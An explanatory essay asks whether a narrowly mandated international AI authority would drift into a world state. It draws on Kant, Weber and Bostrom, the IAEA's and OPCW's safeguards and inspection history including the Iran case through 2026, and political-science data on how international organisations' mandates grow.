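# Would a Narrowly Mandated International AI Authority Become a World State?

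## What is a world state, and why did Kant reject one?

An international artificial intelligence (AI) authority would be an organisation that governments create by treaty to set standards for the most capable AI systems, inspect them or limit them. None exists yet, but on 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal that could lead to one. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers asked the members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Verification means checking, by inspection, records or technical means, that a party keeps an agreement. An authority that checks AI development everywhere would need to see inside companies, data centres and perhaps armed forces in every country,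 and some people fear that a body with that much reach might end up governing those countries.

An organisation's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its founding treaty gives it. Growth beyond the mandate is called drift, or mission creep. The fear is that an AI authority would drift until it became a world state. Assessing that fear requires a definition of "world state" precise enough that an international body could be powerful without being one.

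### States, world states and singletons

Most definitions of the state start from Max Weber, the German sociologist. In his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation", he defined a state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. People inside a state may still use force, in self-defence for example, but it is legitimate only as far as the state permits it. Weber defined the state by force rather than by its purposes because he thought that states had taken on almost every task and that no task had always belonged to states alone.

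Thomas Hobbes had earlier described the legal side of the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) credits his *Leviathan* (1651) with the classic account of sovereignty as supreme legal coercive authority over a particular population and territory. The encyclopedia defines world government more broadly, as all humankind united under one common political authority. That definition would cover anything from a medieval emperor of the world to a federal republic.

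Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, applied Weber's definition to the whole globe. In a 2003 paper he predicted that a single state will inevitably hold the sole right to use force worldwide, because groups will struggle for recognition from one another until one structure secures it for all of them. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats him as something of an outlier, since practically no one else in the academic debate favoured a centralised, coercive world government. His world state is also less centralised than the term suggests. Countries could keep their own armies, so long as some common structure could command a collective response to threats, and culture, the economy and local politics could stay local.

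If we combine Hobbes and Wendt, a world state is a single authority over the whole world with the final legal say and a monopoly on legitimate force.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a looser idea in his 2006 paper "What is a Singleton?". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world government or a global dictatorship, but it need not be a state. A machine with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, would also qualify. A company could become a singleton without citizens, courts or any claim to legitimacy if its AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

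Bostrom's term is useful here because it applies regardless of legal form. A treaty organisation might keep its modest founding text and still come to hold the powers of a world state in practice. Critics of an AI authority mostly have this kind of de facto world state in mind, since no government is proposing to create one openly.

### Five marks of statehood

Supremacy is hard to observe directly. It is easier to ask, as constitutional lawyers do, who decides how far a body's powers extend. German jurists call the power to decide this *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to decide one's own competence. States have it, while international organisations ordinarily have only the powers their members conferred on them. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany's constitution forbids handing this competence to the European Union (EU).

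The International Court of Justice has a weaker power that can look similar. It rules on disputes about its own jurisdiction, but it does so by interpreting a statute that states wrote. It cannot give itself a new field of law just because it would find one useful.

From these ideas one can assemble five marks of statehood:

1. Unlimited subject matter. Weber's remark about purposes implies this one. A state may take up any topic it likes, from bread prices to burial, without asking another body to enlarge its remit first.
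2. Final say over its own powers. If a dispute arises about whether the body has gone too far, the body itself settles the matter, and it can extend its powers without its members' consent.
3. Its own means of force. This is Weber's and Wendt's criterion. Soldiers or police on loan count only if the lender cannot refuse the order.
4. Its own revenue. Bostrom lists taxation among the things a singleton controls, and there is a practical reason to agree with him. Under the Articles of Confederation, which came into force in 1781, the American Congress could request money from the states but could not tax anyone, and the states often failed to pay. Members can starve a body that lives on contributions.
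5. No right of exit for members. Hobbes's sovereign has authority over subjects, who cannot resign from it. Where members may lawfully leave, each decision of the body rests on their continuing consent.

The list is a working test, as political scientists have no agreed checklist. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 gives criteria for statehood in international law (a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states), but these describe one state among many, and a world state would have no other states to enter into relations with.

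A body can have some of the marks without the others. The EU and the UN both do, and neither is a state. The EU works across a very wide range of subjects and collects customs duties as its own revenue, but it has no army, and members can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member, but the UN depends on its members for troops and money. Each mark also comes in degrees, so counting how many of the five a body has would be a crude measure.

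Of the five marks, a body's final say over its own powers probably deserves the most weight, since a body that has it can give itself the other four. Force comes close behind, because without it powerful members may ignore the body's claim to final say. An organisation with a large budget and no exit clause, but without final say or force, is still far from being a state.

### One problem or many

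International organisations differ in how much they could grow within their own rules. In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) distinguish two basic designs, which they test on 76 organisations. The treaty of a task-specific organisation names one problem and sets out fairly completely what members will do about it. The most common example in AI proposals is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. A general-purpose organisation has an open-ended aim and covers many policy fields. The standard case is the EU, with its treaty commitment to "an ever closer union".

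The reason for the split is trust. Governing at a large scale lowers costs and helps address problems that cross borders, but people resent rule by foreigners with whom they share few norms. Hooghe and colleagues argue that governments respond in one of two ways. They can build on an existing community of related peoples, which keeps membership small but lets members sign a vague contract and work out the details later, since they expect to understand one another. Or they can choose a single problem and admit everyone it affects. Diverse members can then cooperate without agreeing on much else, and they protect themselves by writing down what the organisation is for.

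Article 352 of the EU's treaty shows what an open-ended contract permits. If the Union needs a power that the treaties failed to provide in order to reach one of their objectives, the Council may adopt the necessary measures without a new treaty. The European Commission must propose the measures and the European Parliament must consent. The Council must also act unanimously, so any one government can block them. By the test above, the EU has wide subject matter but lacks the final say.

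A world state would combine universal membership with an unlimited policy portfolio, a combination that is difficult to achieve under this theory. The UN comes nearest, since its membership is worldwide and Hooghe and colleagues rank its portfolio as almost as diverse as a national state's. But although the UN can discuss nearly anything, it has little power to compel. Breadth of subject is separate from strength of authority, so an organisation can have strong authority over a narrow subject, which is what advocates of an AI authority generally want.

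Both designs are ideal types, and no treaty foresees every contingency. Still, a task-specific treaty has to define its task, and for AI that takes some technical vocabulary. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level yet built. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Developers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers, and they measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the threshold in about a month. Regulators like compute because inspectors can count physical chips and data centres, whereas a model's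 abilities are difficult to measure and even harder to predict.

### Kant's case against a world state

The idea that a single authority over everyone would become a tyranny is much older than AI. Its best-known statement comes from the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who set it out in three works of the 1790s. He had earlier been open to central power. In a 1784 essay, he expected war to drive states into a great federation, where even the smallest state would get its security from "a united power" and the law-governed decisions of a united will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him.

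Kant warned about despotism in his 1793 essay, usually known as "Theory and Practice". *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) quotes the passage at length. Kant argues that just as violence among individuals eventually pushes them to accept public law and a civil constitution, constant war should push states, even against their will, into a "cosmopolitan constitution" that covers them all. But if universal peace of that kind would be still more dangerous to freedom, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", then the same pressure must bring states into a federation under a commonly agreed right of nations, without a single head. As evidence, he notes in a parenthesis that states that grew too large have become despotic more than once. The argument is conditional, and he does not explain in this passage why size should have that effect.

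Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) is a mock treaty with preliminary articles, definitive articles and supplements. It uses "despotism" in a technical sense that doesn't require cruelty or one-man rule. A government is republican if the power that executes the laws is separate from the power that makes them. It is despotic if the state executes, on its own authority, laws it has made itself, so that the ruler treats the public will as his own private will. By this definition, a king can govern in a republican manner, while a direct democracy in which everyone both makes and executes the law is necessarily despotic.

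The second definitive article bases international right on a federation of free states. Kant again compares states to individuals in a state of nature, who endanger each other merely by living side by side. Each may demand that its neighbours join it in a lawful arrangement. But he does not extend the comparison to a single state of all peoples, for two reasons. First, a state consists of a superior who legislates and a people who obey, so many peoples in one state would become a single people, leaving no separate states for international right to govern. Second, others may force an individual in the state of nature to accept law because he has none, but a state already has a legal constitution inside its borders and so, in Kant's view, has outgrown the right of others to force a wider one on it.

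A few paragraphs later, Kant seems to argue the other way. He says that, according to reason, states can leave their lawless condition only as individuals did, by giving up their wild freedom, accepting binding public laws and forming a "state of peoples" that would finally include everyone on earth. But states do not want this, he says, so they reject in practice what is right in theory. A "negative surrogate", a federation that prevents war and keeps expanding, must then take the place of the positive idea of a world republic. So in the same article Kant argues that a state of peoples is a contradiction and concedes that reason calls for one. Kant scholars have long disputed how the two fit together, but the text at least makes clear that he did not think a world republic wrong in principle.

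Kant criticizes a world state most strongly in the first supplement, where he considers how one might actually arise. He writes that every state, or its ruler, would like to achieve lasting peace by ruling the whole world. But he thinks separate independent states, even though their coexistence is itself a condition of war, are better than states merged under one power that has outgrown the others and become a "universal monarchy". He argues that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that "a soulless despotism" destroys the seeds of good and finally falls into anarchy.

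Fang points out that eighteenth-century writers used "universal monarchy" for any supreme power, with or without a monarch, that claimed to intervene in the affairs of all states by regulation and coercion.

Kant makes two objections in that sentence. A world state would be too strong, because nobody could resist it, and too weak, because laws made so far away would have little influence on the people under them. He evidently thought the two were connected, and that as law lost its force, government would become despotic and finally collapse into anarchy. However, he does not explain why weak law would lead to despotism, which is the step a modern reader would most want him to defend.

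In the supplement, Kant also identifies differences of language and religion as obstacles to a universal monarchy, because they keep peoples apart. He concedes that these differences breed hatred and supply pretexts for war, but argues that as culture grows they can lead to a peace maintained by a balance of forces in lively competition. Despotism instead makes peace by weakening every force, and he calls the result the "graveyard of freedom".

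By 1797 Kant's emphasis had shifted. Section 61 of the *Metaphysics of Morals* argues that whatever states win or keep through war is theirs only provisionally, and that their rights could become final only in a universal union of states, formed much as a people forms a state. But if such a union covered too large a territory, governing it and protecting each of its members would eventually become impossible. Several such unions would bring back the state of war. Perpetual peace is therefore an idea that nobody can fully carry out, although states can come steadily closer to it and have a duty to try. This argument rejects a world state because it could not govern or protect its members, and does not mention despotism.

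### The league he proposed instead

Kant knew of the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's 1713 proposal that the sovereigns of Europe form an irrevocable alliance with a permanent congress to judge their disputes. If a member defied the congress, all the others would go to war with it at common expense. Kant kept the idea of a lasting association but without the enforcement.

Kant's pacific federation, or *foedus pacificum*, is meant to end all wars, not just one as a peace treaty does. It is not meant to acquire the powers of a state. It would secure each member's freedom without subjecting members to public laws and coercion, as individuals must be when they leave the state of nature. Kant hoped the federation would spread by attracting members. A powerful and enlightened people might form a republic, which he believed would by nature incline to peace, and other states would then join it one after another.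 In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes the association as a permanent congress of states, a voluntary meeting that its members can dissolve at any time, unlike the union of the American states, which rests on a constitution and which they therefore cannot dissolve.

Kant's league has none of the five marks of a world state. Its only purpose is to prevent war, and its members keep the final say. Kant gives it no troops and no power to tax, and any member may leave. He acknowledged that even with such a limited league in place, there would be a constant danger of war breaking out again.

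## What can the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate do, and how have their powers grown?

Unlike Kant's league, two modern task-specific organisations have inspectors. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, dates from 1957, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has overseen the ban on chemical weapons since 1997. Both have had decades to grow into governments, if narrow inspectorates tend to do that.

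### How a nuclear safeguards case runs

For most countries, the IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty requires every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Joining is voluntary, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. A state that joins also signs a separate agreement with the IAEA, which the agency needs before it can apply these safeguards.

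The state first declares its inventory of nuclear material and the design of each facility that holds it. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At this stage the IAEA depends on the state for the facts it will check.

Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a warehouse would. At the end of each period they work out how much material is missing from the books:

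material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The answer is seldom exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and residue collects in pipes. Inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. They also compare amounts with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a first bomb might need. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. Just before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities.

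Inspectors visit to compare the state's accounts with its nuclear material. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. They depend on the state to issue visas and open the gates, and it can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023. Routine inspections reach only agreed points in declared facilities. If the IAEA's Director General suspects activity elsewhere, he can request a special inspection, and the 35-member Board of Governors can declare it essential and urgent. A state that still refuses is in breach of its agreement, but the inspectors cannot force their way in. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and later left the NPT.

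The IAEA's Board decides by majority vote whether a state has broken its agreement, so the accused state has no veto. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the Board has considerable discretion in practice. After finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025, the Board postponed the report three times before voting for it in September 2026.

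The IAEA can inspect a state only with that state's consent. Its Board can withdraw the agency's technical help and can recommend suspending a member's privileges, which the General Conference of all members decides by a two-thirds majority. Only the Security Council can go further, by ordering sanctions or authorising force, which requires nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

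The IAEA's safeguards operation is small. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, by the IAEA's count. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is an average of about 40 people in the field each day worldwide. The IAEA has roughly 300 inspectors and a regular budget of somewhat over €400 million a year, more than a third of which pays for safeguards. Member states fund this budget and often pay late.

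### Who enlarged the IAEA's powers?

Early safeguards applied to single items, such as a reactor whose supplier insisted on checks. For the NPT, a committee open to all IAEA members negotiated a model agreement in 1970 and 1971 that covered all the nuclear material in a country. Governments themselves had greatly extended the IAEA's reach, but they also set limits. West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries, worried about commercial secrets and cost, and the model agreement confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points".

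Iraq exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors had regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre without reporting a violation. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in the country and to destroy or remove what it found. Inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings that their routine visits had not covered. The IAEA's powers in Iraq were the strongest it has ever held, but they applied only to that country and had the backing of the military coalition that had defeated it.

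The general reforms that followed were milder. In 1992 the Board affirmed that the IAEA already had the right to conduct special inspections at undeclared sites. It also asked states to submit the design of a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. The earlier rule had normally required designs only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

IAEA staff then drew up a longer list of improvements and sorted it by legal basis. In 1995 the Board let the staff proceed with those that existing agreements allowed, such as swabbing for traces of uranium in places inspectors could already enter. The rest needed new authority, so states negotiated them separately, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

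A state that adopts the protocol reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two. But each government decides whether to accept the protocol. By June 2025, 28 years after the Board approved the text, it was in force in 144 states, and another 47 had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and has not applied it since February 2021. Until Iran does so again, the IAEA says, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

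States therefore granted most of the IAEA's added powers, and the most intrusive general one applies only in countries that individually accepted it. The clearest exception is the IAEA's "state-level concept". In the 2000s its staff began to plan inspections around a country's nuclear activities as a whole rather than facility by facility, drawing on satellite images and open sources. Russia and several other members objected in 2012 that the staff had developed this approach without the members' approval. The Director General had to defend it in two long reports to the Board, and it survived. The staff had taken more discretion over how to use their existing access, but no state had to give them access it had not agreed to.

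### Iran since June 2025

Since 2018, inspectors had been investigating uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate with this investigation amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all for their safety.

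Inspectors have been slow to regain access to Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July 2025. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 inspectors spent three days at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the only site Iran had let them visit since the new attacks. Iran said that the strikes and continuing threats made normal inspections impractical. But the June 2025 strikes had left 13 of its declared facilities unaffected, so bomb damage cannot fully explain the limits on access.

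Elsewhere the IAEA has had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles moving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is. In June 2026 it told its Board that it could say nothing about the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

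The Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The previous referral, in 2006, led the Council to order Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then to impose sanctions when Iran refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). This time the great powers disagreed. About a week after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 members supported it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). When Grossi addressed the Council in October, the two countries voted against putting the subject on the agenda.

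The deadlock continued into late November. The IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and Grossi was encouraging Tehran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At the Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

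Israel and the United States supplied all the force in this case, without Security Council authorisation. The IAEA could not protect the facilities it had been inspecting, return its staff to them or trace the uranium afterwards. Grossi objected on the first day of the bombing, reminding the Board that the IAEA's members had declared in a resolution that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

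Iran nonetheless accuses the IAEA of having helped the attackers. Grossi told reporters in October 2025 that he "vigorously" rejected this and that no one could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action (The National, 2025). The Board's finding came only a day before the first bombs, which makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't show that the finding caused the attack. Still, an inspectorate can't control what well-armed governments do with its findings, and inspectors of AI would face the same problem.

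The case suggests weakness rather than a drift towards statehood. The organisation was still asking for incremental steps 17 months after its inspectors had to leave, which an organisation becoming a state would be unlikely to do.

### The OPCW learns to name culprits

The OPCW has more members than the IAEA and, on paper, a stronger right of entry. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, 193 states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2018, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not. Members must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection, and inspectors also visit chemical plants. The organisation has about 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year.

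The OPCW's most intrusive tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. States consent to this when they join the convention, whereas an IAEA special inspection needs the state's consent at the time. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. The host can still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what inspectors see. The OPCW's staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves, and no member has requested one in nearly three decades. Governments may fear that a rival would respond with a challenge of its own, or that a search that found nothing would clear a guilty state.

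The most disputed expansion of the OPCW's powers was over assigning blame for chemical attacks. Originally, it could report that chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who had used them. In 2015, the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The investigation concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate that November, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament.

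Britain and its allies then took the matter to the conference of all OPCW members, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the OPCW's own staff identify those behind attacks in Syria that the joint investigation had not covered. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), also allowed the staff to help any other member that asked who was responsible for an attack on its territory.

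The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. It got 77 per cent, though the 82 members that voted for it were only 42 per cent of the membership.

Russia declared its "categorical disagreement", arguing that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that assigning blame is an important part of that power. Iran said that the convention gave the OPCW's staff neither the right nor the duty to attribute responsibility. Supporters replied that attribution fell within the convention's scope, while opponents held that it required a formal amendment. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Russia or Syria could have blocked one alone, but neither could alone block a decision that needed only two-thirds of those voting.

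The supporters had some basis in the convention's text. It tells the conference to promote the convention's "object and purpose", and an annex already required inspectors to report anything they learned about the origin of a chemical weapon. Russia's claim that naming a culprit is coercion is weak, because the OPCW cannot punish anyone it names. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because investigating who carried out an attack is a larger task than passing on clues found along the way, and a majority assigned it over the objections of members that had never agreed to it.

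Member states, rather than the staff, decided to grant this power, although the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, had complained publicly that no mechanism existed to hold users of chemical weapons fully accountable. Member states also kept control of the money. In October 2018 a budget that included the new work fell one vote short in the Executive Council, where it needed two-thirds of all members and received 27 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full conference passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27 and rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision.

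The new investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. The OPCW has no police and relies on its host country for security. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters in The Hague, preparing to hack its networks.

### The five marks applied

The OPCW comes closer than the IAEA to deciding its own powers, because a large enough majority of its members can interpret the convention as giving it a new task. The two are much alike on the other criteria.

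| Mark of statehood | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited subject matter | No: nuclear technology only | No: chemical weapons and related chemicals only |
| Final say over its own powers | No: the Additional Protocol binds only states that accept it | In part: two-thirds of members voting can extend its tasks by interpretation, but one opposing vote blocks an amendment |
| Its own means of force | None | None |
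| Its own revenue | No: depends on members' contributions | No: depends on members' contributions |
| No right of exit | No: members may leave the IAEA, and the NPT on three months' notice | No: members may leave on 90 days' notice |

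## How often do narrowly mandated organisations outgrow their mandates?

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has come close to becoming a state, but they are only two of several hundred organisations. Political scientists have tracked the tasks of many more over several decades. They disagree about what makes an organisation grow, and each proposed cause implies a different forecast for an AI authority.

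### Staff, states and spillover

Officials may want their organisations to grow for selfish reasons. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that bureaucrats seek larger budgets, which bring them security and promotion. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore gave a more charitable account in a 1999 article and a 2004 book, *Rules for the World*. They argued that international officials have authority because people regard them as impartial experts, and that this lets them define the problem they work on. Officials who sincerely want to solve a problem often find that its causes lie outside their remit, so they seek a larger one. One of Barnett and Finnemore's cases is the UN refugee agency, which governments set up in 1950 for three years, mainly to protect people displaced in Europe by the Second World War. Its staff gradually extended their work to other continents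 and to people who had never left their own countries. The UN General Assembly dropped the time limit in 2003.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot pay what they owe abroad, has a mandate that is especially easy to stretch, because almost anything can affect a country's finances. Liu's *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026) quotes an Australian Treasury paper: "The challenge is knowing when to stop". A former senior IMF official told Liu that the mandate had never changed, only the range of things the staff treated as critical to it. This is how the IMF came to work on climate, health and gender.

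Governments can also expand an organisation's mandate themselves, because they often find it quicker to give a new task to an existing organisation than to found another. For example, they widened the IAEA's access after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme. If governments are the main cause of growth, an organisation grows when its powerful members want it to and stops when they lose interest.

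Ernst Haas, another political scientist, thought that an organisation's role could grow because solving one problem exposes the next, and because firms and trade unions that benefit from the new rules start to lobby for more of them. He called this "spillover". In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied six countries that had created a common market in coal and steel. After they abolished tariffs, their railways still charged for each load as if its journey had ended at the border and a new one had begun. This made foreign coal more expensive, so the common market needed common rules on freight. By 1975, after France under Charles de Gaulle had resisted further integration for years, Haas was calling his own and similar theories obsolescent.

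If Niskanen is right, an AI authority would try to expand regardless of what governments wanted. If governments drive expansion, the authority's growth would depend on the United States, China and perhaps a few others. On Haas's theory, it would depend mainly on how closely AI is connected to other fields, such as energy and trade.

### Sixty years of formal mandates

The longest record of formal mandates is the one that Hooghe and colleagues built for their 76 organisations. For every year from 1950 to 2010, they recorded which of 25 policy fields each organisation was responsible for, using eight kinds of legal, financial and organisational evidence. They also read each founding text to decide whether its purpose was specific or open-ended. The two types of organisation developed very differently:

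| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the sample | 32 | 44 |
| Median number of member states | 10 | 110 |
| New policy fields per year | 0.185 | 0.022 |
| New policy fields from founding to 2010 | 6.2 | About 1 |
| New members per year | 0.31 | 1.30 |

At these rates, a general-purpose organisation takes on a new policy field about every five years and a task-specific one about every 45. Task-specific organisations grew mostly by admitting more countries.

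Hooghe and colleagues then tested whether the founding contract and "community" predict a widening portfolio. Community means how far the members share a religion, a culture, a region, a type of political regime and a legal tradition. They report that these two factors explain more than half of the variation in portfolios over time. The share is slightly below half in most versions of the model that include other possible causes, according to *Online appendix for “A Theory of International Organization”* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019). An open-ended contract was associated with about 1.1 to 1.4 extra policy fields per decade. Whether members were rich or poor, or whether one of them dominated the rest, made no reliable difference.

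Some of that statistical fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers multiplied their scores for contract and community by the organisation's age. Both therefore rise automatically as an organisation gets older, and most portfolios also grow with age. The simple comparison of yearly rates is easier to trust.

It is harder to tell whether a narrow treaty restrains anyone, because governments that want a limited organisation write a limited treaty and may still want a limited organisation 60 years later. Hooghe and colleagues accept this, saying that it makes little sense to claim that the contract causes the portfolio, because governments anticipate both when they design the organisation. Their figures therefore show that governments that wanted a narrow body usually got one. The figures are weaker evidence that the treaty would hold if powerful members changed their minds.

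Hooghe and colleagues would, however, expect a task-specific organisation to broaden if the problem it deals with spreads into new areas, as AI may well do.

The UN is an exception. It has an open-ended contract, though the model in the online appendix puts the chance of this at only 13 per cent for an organisation with its characteristics. The governments that founded it were coming out of a world war, so the tendency for global organisations not to be broad may be weakest just after a catastrophe.

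Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering cooperation*, used similar data to study organisations' power instead of their subject matter. They scored 41 regional organisations from 1950 to 2019 on how much authority members had delegated to independent secretariats, courts and parliaments, on a scale from 0 (governments control everything) to 1. In the 20 organisations with a continuous record since 1975, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.29. But the scores of six of the 41 organisations never changed, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended with less delegation than it began with.

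Lenz and colleagues explain the differences with an updated version of Haas's theory. An open-ended contract lets members add policy fields without renegotiating the organisation's purpose. More fields make decisions more complicated, so members hand more of the work to independent bodies. Mercosur, a South American bloc whose treaty aims at an "ever closer union", reformed its institutions eight times and delegated more each time. The North American Free Trade Agreement, which dates from the same period but had a fixed goal, was reformed once in about 30 years, with marginal effects. Lenz and colleagues report that support for their argument holds across a range of statistical models. They also expect public opposition in democracies to slow the growth of delegation, which did level off in the 2010s. A related study, *Institutional pioneers in world politics*, found that the EU's example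 led other regional organisations to delegate more only where their commitments were open-ended.

In the data from Lenz and colleagues, three of the 16 organisations that started with a fixed purpose (the Benelux Union, the Caribbean Community and the East African body IGAD) later adopted an open-ended one. That is nearly one in five, a higher rate than the slow growth of task-specific portfolios would suggest. But all three were small groups of neighbouring countries, and their members agreed to the change.

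### What the staff work on

Looking only at an organisation's formal mandate can miss drift, because staff may move into new work without any change in the rules. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, has been formally responsible for education since its founding, but education makes up a declining share of what its new staff do. Liu found this in job advertisements, which describe the work a department needs done and which governments rarely check.

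Liu collected 630,500 advertisements published by 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu labelled 3,106 of them by hand and used these to train a language model, which sorted the rest into 27 subjects. Liu then looked at two moments when a subject suddenly became more urgent: the negotiations for the Paris climate agreement in 2015 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, Liu compared the change in organisations that the issue could plausibly affect with the change in organisations far removed from it, such as an African bureau for livestock. Liu excluded organisations that already had the issue as a core task.

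Liu found significant growth in work on AI and climate only in organisations whose leading member state prioritised the subject. Liu defines the leading member as the one with the largest economy and measures its priorities mainly by its speeches to the UN General Assembly. After ChatGPT appeared, organisations whose leading member had started to prioritise AI raised the share of new jobs devoted to AI and telecommunications by 23.7 percentage points, enough to take an organisation from 5 per cent to almost 29 per cent. For climate, Liu estimates that new staff's climate work rose by 27.5 per cent, equivalent to 121 extra climate staff for each of 43 organisations.

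Growth could also reverse. In the year after Donald Trump won the November 2016 presidential election, the climate share of new jobs at development organisations in which the United States had the largest economy fell by about 26 percentage points relative to organisations led by other countries. Across all American-led organisations, the fall was 8.6 points and not statistically significant.

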